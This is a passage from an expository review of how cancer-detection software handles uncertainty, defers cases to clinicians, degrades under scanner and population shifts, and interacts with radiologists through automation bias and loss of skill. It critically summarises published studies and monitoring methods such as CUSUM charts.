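A risk–coverage curve shows the risk and coverage at each threshold. Coverage here is the share of cases that the software decides, which differs from its meaning in conformal prediction, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Suppose software makes 50 errors when it decides all of 1,000 cases, a risk of 5%. If it decides only the 800 cases it is most certain about, it makes 16 errors, and the risk falls to 2%. If it decides only the top 500, it makes four errors, and the risk falls to 0.8%. If the uncertainty measure were worthless, the risk would stay at about 5% however many cases the software deferred.

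In screening, such a curve has the same weakness as overall coverage. Software that called every mammogram normal would have a risk of only 0.8%, so researchers need to count missed cancers separately.

Better calibration does not necessarily improve the curve, which depends on whether wrong answers have higher uncertainty than correct ones. Maganti tried temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides *z* by a constant, but it did not improve deferral. For a single yes-or-no score, the scaling moves all the probabilities towards or away from 50% without changing which cases are the most certain.

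### CoDoC

An uncertain case is worth deferring to the clinician only if the clinician is likely to do better. CoDoC, a system that Google researchers published in 2023, takes this into account. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes how it works. For each past case, CoDoC needs the diagnostic software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates, for every possible score, whether the software or the clinician was more often right, then defers new cases whose scores fall in the ranges where the clinician did better. It never analyses the image itself, so a hospital could add it to a product that it can't modify.

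The raw data are too sparse to do this directly, since many scores have only one or two cancers near them. CoDoC therefore smooths the data by combining the data at each score with data from neighbouring scores. Without smoothing, many different thresholds can fit the past cases equally well, and there is no way to tell which will work on new cases.

The main test used stored mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. For deferred cases, it used the result of the original double reading.

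| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Compared with double reading, the first CoDoC setting would have found about 14 more cancers and raised about 250 more false alarms. The second would have raised about 200 fewer false alarms with no loss of sensitivity, and cut the reading work by about two thirds. Google DeepMind (2023) reports 25% fewer false alarms, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 21%.

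The results are strong, but the first setting is less clearly an improvement than the paper suggests. Dvijotham and colleagues call its specificity non-inferior using a margin of five percentage points, which would have allowed almost 1,300 additional false alarms in this group.

CoDoC also depends on the software and the clinicians making different mistakes. The researchers tested five products for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and deferral helped with three. For the other two, no rule based on the score could have produced a significant improvement. All the tests used opinions that clinicians had already given, so the results may not hold if clinicians read a case differently after learning that the software had abstained.

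### Clearing the certain cases

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a simpler rule, which Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested on 41,469 stored mammograms from Utrecht. The software gave each mammogram a probability of cancer and an uncertainty based on the entropy of its most suspicious region. When the uncertainty was low, the software decided alone whether to recall the woman. Otherwise two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

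The researchers chose the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half. The software gave a certain result for 38% of the mammograms. The combined system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and recall rates were also almost the same (23.6 and 23.9 per 1,000). The software's AUC was 0.96 for certain results and 0.87 for uncertain ones, so the uncertainty measure separated easier cases from harder ones. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, which fits the idea that dense tissue hides information. About 19% of recalled women would have been recalled without a radiologist taking part in the decision.

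Other schemes use software only to clear women. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) shows that if radiologists keep the same threshold for recall, clearing some women first can only reduce recalls, both correct and false. Sensitivity can rise only if radiologists recall the remaining women more readily. If they do, the combination can outperform radiologists alone over a range of false-alarm rates, even if the software alone is less accurate than they are.

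Shafie and colleagues built software that clears a mammogram if its score falls below a threshold. During training, they repeatedly recalculated the threshold and penalised the network whenever an image with cancer scored close to it. In a Canadian test group of 4,797 women, 119 of whom had cancer, the software cleared 19.7%. The upper limit for the cancer rate among the cleared women, at 99% confidence, was 0.70%, which is the limit that one cancer among 947 cleared women would give.

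The researchers call this certified dismissal, but the guarantee is limited. In this group, 2.5% of the women had cancer, so an upper limit of 0.70% among the women cleared is a real reduction. In an ordinary screening programme, where about 0.8% have cancer, the same limit would show very little, because women cleared at random would have a rate almost as low. To show with 99% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a programme would need about 4,600 cleared women with no cancers among them. The software was also fairly weak, with an AUC of 0.72, and the researchers set its threshold using only about 30 cancers.

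### The framework presented at RSNA 2026

At RSNA's 2026 conference, researchers including Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital presented a framework to help radiologists, who still read every mammogram, decide when to rely on the software. Hall (2026) describes its three zones in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*. Positive results are reliable in the rule-in zone, and negative results in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, the researchers suggest that radiologists use their own judgement.

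| | Unassisted | Standard software | With the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Hall's summary gives the framework's sensitivity as 93% and the main text gives 95%, but either would be a very large improvement. Differences in specificity, positive predictive value and AUC were not statistically significant.

The negative predictive values show how unusual the test set was. A value of 66.4% means that about a third of the women whom unassisted radiologists cleared had cancer, whereas in screening that share is a fraction of 1%. If 0.9% of women had cancer and specificity were 80%, the same sensitivities would give negative predictive values of about 99.6% without the framework and 99.9% with it.

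It is also unclear why sensitivity rose. If radiologists had become better at distinguishing cancer from healthy tissue, the AUC should have risen too. They may instead have become more willing to call a mammogram suspicious. That would normally lower specificity, but a small study could fail to detect the change. Bahl said that larger studies with more varied groups of women are needed. The framework is a promising way to present uncertainty, but there is little evidence yet about its effect in ordinary screening.

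### Confident errors

Deferral can't catch an error when the software's uncertainty is low, because the rule sends only uncertain cases to radiologists. In the Utrecht study, a 52-year-old woman had specks of calcium in her right breast. The first radiologist judged the mammogram normal, the second found it suspicious, and arbitration led to a recall and a diagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ. The software gave her a low probability of cancer with low uncertainty, so the combined system would have cleared her without a radiologist looking. The software also scored two other women's cancers too low, but the uncertainty was high enough to send their mammograms to radiologists.

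*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) attributes some such errors to uncertainty measures that detect how unusual an image is rather than how likely the software is to be wrong. A rule based on unusualness could send a radiologist an easily judged mammogram of an unusually shaped breast, and clear an ordinary-looking mammogram that contains a faint cancer.

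A stricter threshold catches some confident errors, but it also defers more correct decisions. The 52-year-old's uncertainty was 0.57 on the study's scale. A threshold low enough to defer her would also have deferred every other woman with an uncertainty of 0.57 or more, nearly all of them healthy. CoDoC has the same limitation because it must make the same decision for two patients with the same score, even if a radiologist could easily see that only one of them has cancer.

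Even perfectly calibrated software would miss some cancers. If it correctly gives 10,000 women a 0.1% probability of cancer, about ten of them have it, but their scores are the same as those of the other 9,990. Finding them takes information that the score does not contain, such as a radiologist's independent reading, another kind of scan or a symptom that appears later. A radiologist who rechecked a random 1,000 of the cleared mammograms could expect about one cancer among them, and might not be able to see it.

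## Uncertainty in new hospitals and patient groups

Calibration and conformal guarantees hold only for patients similar to those the developers tested them on. A distribution shift is a difference between the images or patients developers used to build and test a system and those clinicians later use it on. When there is a shift, a clinician is unsure both whether a patient has cancer and how often the software is wrong at their hospital.

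The operating point is often the first thing to fail, because the threshold is fixed but the scores can shift. Suppose the scores of healthy women follow a bell curve, with 5% above the threshold. If a new machine raises every woman's score by half a standard deviation, the software flags 12.6% of healthy women. If the machine lowers every score by the same amount, the software flags only 1.6% of them and misses more cancers. In both cases the software still ranks the women in the same order, so the shift can't be detected from the AUC.

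### Scanners and slide stains

Mammography machines differ in their detectors, X-ray dose and the way they sharpen the image. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) measured how these differences affect ProFound AI. The researchers ran the software on 22,673 stored mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, first with one threshold for all machines (a score of 23 out of 100) and then with a separate threshold for each make.

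| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged, shared threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity, shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Separate threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged, separate threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity, separate threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

Scores on Philips images remained about 10 points lower after adjustment for age, breast density and other factors, so differences between the women don't explain the gap. A more likely cause is that the manufacturer had trained the software mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. A separate threshold helped, but the software still missed eight of the 35 cancers on Philips images, while the original double reading had missed two. The software was licensed for all three makes, and the programme did not know about the difference beforehand.

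Another product's results may shift in the opposite direction. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three systems on Swedish mammograms. When they set the threshold on GE images and applied it to Philips images, the systems flagged too many women. The systems found 11% to 33% more cancers but produced 1.6 to 5.4 times the expected number of false positives. When the threshold was set on Philips images and applied to GE images, they found 13% to 33% fewer cancers. A hospital therefore can't use a correction worked out for a different product.

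Pathology laboratories stain tissue differently, and scanners record the colours differently. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that a model's output for the same tissue can change with the scanner, although it tested the prediction of a gene mutation from lung cancer slides rather than cancer detection. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* tested the detection of carcinoma in biopsies from three sources, with the same threshold for all. Specificity was 93.0% at the laboratory that had supplied the training images, 95.5% at one outside laboratory and 83.1% at another. False alarms were therefore more than twice as common at the third laboratory as at the first, although the 83.1% figure comes from only 65 benign samples.

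Newer models may be less affected by differences in staining and scanners. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found several of them fairly robust, especially when the training included a few slides with varied stains. That study used images of sarcomas, not carcinomas.

### Software updates

An update to a mammography machine's image-processing software can suddenly change an AI system's scores. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which new software made an AI system recall several times as many women, although people could hardly see any difference in the images.

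In an audit of 498 British machines, each of the seven models was running between two and seven versions of its workstation software across the machines. Dose settings on Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard, and one centre appeared to use its own image processing. A test at one hospital covers only a few of these combinations of model, software and settings.

Updates to the AI software can also change its results. Larsen and colleagues found in Norway that the newer version of Transpara gave its highest score to more of the cancers found at screening, but also to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%. The number of interval cancers with the highest score hardly changed, but 24 of the 200 lost that score and 23 others gained it. If a hospital uses the score to decide whose images get a second reader, an update changes which women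 with cancer get one, even when overall accuracy looks stable.

### A different share of people with cancer

As with scans for pancreatic cancer, a smaller share of the software's flags is correct where cancer is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. At the prostate laboratory with the lowest specificity, 99 of 164 samples contained cancer, and 89% of the flags were correct. If only 10% of the samples had contained cancer, 37% of the flags would have been correct.

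Sensitivity may change as well, because a group with many cancers often has more advanced ones, which are easier to see. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* describes this problem in its test set of 150 prostate slides, 109 of which contained cancer. More than half of these cancers were in the two highest grade groups, and only four were in the lowest. Good results on such a set are weak evidence that the AI can detect small, low-grade carcinomas.

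### Density, age, ethnicity and skin tone

Software may do worse in a group of patients because the training set included too few of them (epistemic uncertainty) or because their images contain less information, as in dense breasts (aleatoric uncertainty). All three systems Schurz and colleagues tested were most accurate in the least dense breasts and least accurate in the densest. They were also more accurate in women over 70 than in women in their forties. A threshold set on the younger women alone and then used for everyone produced 2.3 to 3.3 times as many false positives as expected.

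Human readers also find dense breasts difficult, so it is fairer to judge software by whether it helps in each group. In MASAI it seems to have helped across age groups and levels of breast density, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. But the trial did not collect data on race or ethnicity, as ecancer notes, so nobody can check whether the benefit was similar across ethnic groups.

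Kelly and colleagues had incomplete data on ethnicity. They found no notable differences between Google's software and the first reader by ethnicity, deprivation, age or breast density. This is reassuring about large differences in the larger groups, but it is weak evidence about the smaller groups. Only 21 women of mixed ethnicity had cancer. The software's sensitivity for them was 4.8 percentage points lower than the reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference. In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers each.

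Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group, which they say would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. If screening finds 8 cancers per 1,000 women, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000 examinations. To reach that number in a group that makes up 2% of those screened, a programme would need to screen roughly a million women in total.

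A patient group can differ from the usual screening population in several ways at once. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* tested software on women who had already had cancer in one breast. At its preset threshold, the software found 271 of 454 cancers in the other breast (59.7%). Nearly all the women were Asian, and they tended to be younger and have denser breasts than most screening groups. The study can't separate the effects of ethnicity, age, density and earlier treatment.

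Skin tone matters most for photographs of the skin, because it changes the image itself. Skin carcinomas are less common in people with dark skin, so collections of past cases tend to include few of them. Suppose a test set has 1,000 carcinomas, only 20 of them on dark skin. If the software finds 95% of the others but only 70% of those 20, its overall sensitivity is still 94.5%, which doesn't reveal the lower sensitivity on dark skin. Researchers need to record skin tone and report the results for each range of it. Ethnicity is a poor substitute, since skin tone varies widely within ethnic groups.

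### Setting the operating point locally

A hospital can reduce this uncertainty by testing the software on its own images before relying on it. Kelly and colleagues did this at two London screening services, where the software's results did not affect care. They had chosen the software's thresholds using images taken around 2016, and the test began in late 2023. After about two weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

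The software's AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so it still distinguished well between women with and without cancer, and the problem lay mainly in the threshold. Newer machines were probably one cause. In the stored images, the software had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. The mix of patients had also changed, and the human readers had become more selective.

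A stricter threshold lowered the software's recall rate to 6.7% at the first service and 10.0% at the second. The researchers had aimed for a rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The software just met that target at the first service, but at the second its rate was still more than five points above the first reader's.

They could act after two weeks because a recall rate can be measured without waiting for diagnoses. Checking sensitivity takes much longer because it requires confirmed cancers. The whole test included 9,266 women, of whom 73 had a cancer found at screening. With 73 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 70% to 88%.

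A hospital with few cancer cases risks more false positives if it sets the AI's threshold using cancers from different years than its healthy cases. When Schurz and colleagues combined healthy women from early years with cancers from later ones, the resulting threshold increased false positives by 87% to 130%, mainly because the machines and their software had changed in between.

### Why a decline is hard to notice

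Even a well-chosen threshold can stop working later, and the resulting drop in sensitivity can be hard to distinguish from chance. If a site screened 20,000 women a year and 8 per 1,000 had cancer, there would be 160 cancers to find. The site would expect to find 128 of them at 80% sensitivity and 112 at 70%. But chance alone typically moves the yearly count by about 11 (the square root of 128), so the site would find 112 or fewer in about one year in 12 even if sensitivity had stayed at 80%.

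Suppose the site investigates whenever it finds 105 cancers or fewer, which is two standard deviations below 128. It then has about a one in four chance of noticing the fall to 70% in any one year. If it adds up its counts over four years, the chance rises to about 80%. These figures assume that the true cancer rate stays the same, but it may change if older women start attending or more women come for the first time.

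Interval cancers are a clearer signal of a fall in sensitivity. If every missed cancer causes symptoms before the next screening, their number rises from 32 to 48, while chance changes it by only about six. But these cancers take up to two years to appear, so if sensitivity fell on 1 January, the count for women screened that year would not be complete until three years later. By then, the site would have missed about 48 more cancers than it would have without the fall. With screening every three years, as in England, the wait would be a year longer.

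### Signals that appear sooner

Hospitals can watch other things in the meantime, although most of them say little directly about missed cancers.

| Signal | Available after | What a change can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, software version and dose recorded in the image file | Minutes | New equipment or settings |
| Images the software can't read or passes to a clinician | Days or weeks | Images unlike those used in training |
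| Share of images flagged | Days or weeks | A threshold that no longer fits |
| Disagreements between software and readers | Weeks | A change in either of them |
| Share of recalled women who have cancer | Months | More false alarms, or a change in prevalence |
| Cancers found at screening | A year or more | A large fall in sensitivity |
| Interval cancers | Two years or more | Cancers that screening missed |

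The share of cases that software defers to a pathologist can give an early warning when it is used on images from a new source. The thyroid software that Pham Ngoc tested deferred 45% of cases on images from the original source and 67% on images from elsewhere. A laboratory could notice such a rise before any diagnoses were confirmed.

The share of images flagged is also quick to measure. If the software flags 7% of women, the imaginary site expects about 27 flags a week, give or take five. A doubling would be obvious within a week. A rise to 31 would not, because ordinary weeks often reach that number. For small changes like this, hospitals can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up the weekly excess:

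new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's flags − 27 − 2)

The allowance of 2 stops ordinary variation from building up in the total. If the site investigates when the total reaches 25, it would detect a lasting rise to 31 flags after about 12 weeks on average and would have a false alarm about once in eight years. The site can use a second chart to detect falls in the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends CUSUM for gradual changes, which methods that compare one period with another tend to miss.

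A change in the patients can also trigger the alarm. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, which tested monitoring of chest X-ray software, adjusts for age and sex but acknowledges that this may not capture every difference between patients. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tried CUSUM charts for subgroups. But at the imaginary site, a group making up 2% of the women would have only about three cancers a year, too few for a chart of missed cancers to be much use.

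A more basic weakness of the flag rate is that nearly all flags are on healthy women. If the software began to miss 16 more cancers a year while healthy women's scores stayed the same, its yearly flags would fall from 1,400 to 1,384, a drop too small to detect on any chart. After an update to the AI software, a hospital can rerun it on a fixed set of past mammograms with known cancers. This would reveal a loss of sensitivity caused by the update, but not one caused by a change in the mammography machines, because the old images stay the same.

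Combining data from many hospitals helps detect a problem they all share. Thirty sites like the imaginary one would expect to find 320 cancers a month between them, and a fall to 280 would stand out within a month or two. But if only one site declined by the same proportion, the combined yearly total would fall by just 16 out of 3,840. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compared site-by-site and pooled monitoring in a simulation, using software that predicts how breast cancers respond to treatment. Monitoring each site separately detected shifts better, with F1 scores 1.4% to 10.3% higher. A programme needs both kinds of monitoring and a rule for responding to alarms, such as Vara's policy of returning the site to full reading by radiologists.

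## Oversight: what a clinician's check adds

Most uses of cancer-detection software give a clinician the final say, so they depend on the clinician catching the software's errors. Returning a hospital to full reading by radiologists also protects patients only if the radiologists catch those errors. In experiments, clinicians correct many of the software's false alarms but are less reliable at finding the cancers it misses.

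### Four conditions for an effective check

A clinician's check is effective oversight only if it meets four conditions:

- The clinician has enough time to examine the case.
- The clinician has the relevant information, including how often the software is wrong.
- The clinician can judge the case independently of the software's advice.
- The clinician has the power to overrule the software.

Radiologists have little time for each image in screening. Eisemann and colleagues describe them reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on each mammogram the software had tagged as normal. An experienced reader can judge many normal mammograms that quickly, but 16 seconds leaves little time to look for something the software has missed.

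Cases take longer to resolve when the clinician and the software disagree. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated disagreements between one human reader and Google's software, using stored mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, replacing the second reader with software halved the number of human readings but raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the total time still falls by about a third.

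Clinicians often have information that the software lacks. The London arbitrators said that a woman's earlier mammograms, when they had them, changed their decision in 60% of cases. But clinicians rarely know how often the software is wrong at their own hospital, and they can't easily learn this from individual patients. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the example, from outside cancer care, of a commercial sepsis warning system used in hundreds of American hospitals. An independent evaluation found that the system missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and the clinicians using it had not realised this.

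In most of the studies described here, clinicians could overrule the software and did so. In MASAI, for instance, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women labelled extra high risk. It is harder for clinicians to form a judgement that the software hasn't influenced.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own examination should have led to a different conclusion. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms. BI-RADS is a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suspicious and guides the patient's next steps. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining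 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is very large, though smaller among more experienced radiologists. However, the researchers invented the advice, it was wrong far more often than advice from products in use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The table also compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from good suggestions helping. The experiment is strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but weak evidence of how often this happens in screening.

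*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. The NHS allows a second reader to know the first reader's opinion, so the second reading may be less independent than the term "double reading" suggests.

In a newer experiment with a commercial product, described in *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without the software and again six weeks later with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% for the 14 cancers the software had missed. Specificity rose from 21% to 39% for the 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged.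 The readers could dismiss a false mark after looking at it, but the absence of a mark seems to have reassured them.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane attributes the missed cancers to a narrower visual search, which is probably only part of the explanation. The readers' eyes settled 0.44 times a second on those mammograms instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds each time instead of 0.56. These changes seem too small to explain such a large loss of sensitivity, and some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. A narrower search can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately.

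These results are compatible with the higher detection rate in MASAI. Suppose software marks 90% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity for the other 10% falls by 32 percentage points. That lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, but a gain of 3.6 points on the marked cancers would offset the loss. A larger gain would benefit women as a group, but women whose cancers the software missed would still be worse off than with an unaided reader.

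Trainees may be especially vulnerable. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and a management plan, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

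| | Estimate right | Estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, correct category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage residents, correct plan | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents, correct category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced residents, correct plan | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that software can lead a trainee to choose the wrong plan even after classifying a lesion correctly. This may have happened in some cases, since wrong estimates reduced the accuracy of plans more than that of categories. But early-stage residents also got the category wrong more often when the estimate was wrong. For malignant cases, they chose the correct plan in 23 of 25 answers when the estimate was right and 12 of 25 when it was wrong. Because the residents saw no images, the study tests how they respond to advice, not how well they read mammograms.

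### When clinicians reject good advice

Clinicians can also trust the software too little. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) studied how second readers assessed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or a French product called Breast-SlimView read each mammogram first and marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then saw the marks and made the final decision. In half the cases, they knew whether the marks came from a person or software.

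The odds that the second reader overturned a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the software as when it came from a human. Second readers also corrected more errors when they knew the source (19.1%, compared with 13.6%), but nearly all the benefit came from correcting false alarms. The counts below combine human and software first readers and treat each breast separately.

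| Errors in 1,760 readings | After the first reader | After the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 394 | 256 |
| Missed cancers | 52 | 45 |

The second readers found 20 of the 52 missed cancers but dismissed 13 that the software had marked correctly. They corrected 63% of the software's false marks on large, harmless specks of calcium, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

Final decisions were less accurate when the software read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the software raised more false alarms than the radiologists and the second readers let many of them stand. The study had only four second readers and a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening programme, so its findings about how readers behaved are more useful than its accuracy figures.

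The London arbitration study shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. If every woman flagged by either the reader or the software had been recalled, specificity would have been 88.2%. Arbitration raised it to 96.8%, sparing about 3,860 healthy women a recall. But the arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly flagged. Of these cancers, 13 were found at the original screening, 28 were diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers) and 52 were found at the next screening.

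Before arbitration, one reader and the software had flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, about twice the 15.4% flagged by two human readers. Arbitration reduced these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%, removing most of the software's advantage. Arbitrators overruled the software on 84 cancers with a known location. In 36 of these, the software had marked the wrong place, so a recall might not have led to a diagnosis. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer, and these are the clearest missed opportunities.

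A similar pattern appeared during routine screening in ScreenTrustCAD. DOTmed, a medical industry news site, reports that radiologists recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the software and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Among the women recalled, those flagged only by the software were more likely to have cancer, so a higher rate of false alarms does not appear to justify the lower recall rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' concern that radiologists were too ready to accept the software's mistakes and too reluctant to accept its correct assessments.

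### When the software abstains

Deferral assumes that clinicians will judge a case as well after the software abstains as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, using written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and 259 American clinicians. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination.

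Each clinician judged three cases without software and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw every prediction. For the other group, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers only the predictions that the system would withhold.

| | No software | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
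| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did with no software. Although they had confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion, Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took it as a sign that the condition was absent, or focused on other diagnoses because those predictions remained on the screen.

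The result may not fully apply to cancer detection. Mammography software usually makes a single prediction, so when it abstains, no other prediction remains on the screen. Experience with decision-support software may also matter. Omissions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used it and by only two among those who had, although the study was too small to compare the groups reliably. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt the simulations of CoDoC and the Utrecht system, which relied on readings that radiologists had already made. If radiologists interpreted "uncertain" as "probably normal", they would find fewer cancers than the simulations predict.

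### What the DERM check found

*Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, an English evaluation of four sites by the publicly funded research collaboration NIHR ARC KSS, measured how many cancers a clinician's check finds in practice. DERM is skin-lesion software authorised to clear patients on its own, but at these sites a consultant dermatologist reviewed the cases it proposed to discharge.

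The dermatologists overturned 754 proposed discharges, or 36%, which means they checked about 2,090.

| Result of the check | Cases | Per cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed discharges checked | about 2,090 | 299 |
| Discharges overturned | 754 | 108 |
| Overturned, then discharged by hospital dermatologists | 307 | 44 |
| Cancers found | 7 | 1 |

The check therefore found about one cancer for every 300 cases. Because it found only seven cancers, the true rate could plausibly be from one in 150 to one in 750. If each check took two minutes, the dermatologists would have spent about ten hours for each cancer found. By comparison, about one in 17 people urgently referred for suspected skin cancer in England has it.

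Most of the seven were low-risk basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, so a delay would usually have done little harm. The check also kept 747 cases without cancer in the system, including the 307 that hospital dermatologists later discharged. The dermatologists could overrule DERM, but they did so very cautiously.

Removing the clinician's check would slightly raise the estimated return per £1 spent in hospitals, from £1.70 to £2.00, but lower it in the community service, from £1.10 to £1.00. A separate analysis of costs and health effects slightly favoured removal, but inconsistent data made it inconclusive.

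These seven cancers are too few to show how often the check would prevent a missed melanoma, which could do more harm than several late diagnoses of basal cell carcinoma. The evaluation found no sign of patients returning within six months of a discharge that the dermatologists had wrongly agreed to, but six months is a short time for slow-growing cancers. Staff and patients found the check reassuring, and some staff opposed removing it. That reassurance has some value, but it is not evidence that the check makes patients much safer.

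### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on software every day may become worse at judging cases without it. The best-known evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four colonoscopy centres in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies performed without software in the three months before the centres introduced it with those performed without it in the three months after. The share of patients with at least one detected adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

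Such a fall would matter if it were real and lasting, but the study can't establish either. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the study was not randomised and covered short periods in one country, so a change in patients or season, or an existing trend, could explain some of the difference. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for several recorded factors, but they could not adjust for factors they had not measured.

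A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their access to AI software. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
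|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. Six endoscopists got worse, five improved and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance would produce. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. The experienced group's confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced group had gained about 17 months of practice by the last period, which could have hidden some loss. Three of its members performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that period.

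The two studies also differed in that the Polish endoscopists were still using the software for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may decline during use and recover afterwards. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a hospital that uses software every day and occasionally has to work without it. Neither study measured how well endoscopists notice the software's errors while it is running, which is the skill oversight requires.

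### Ways to improve the check

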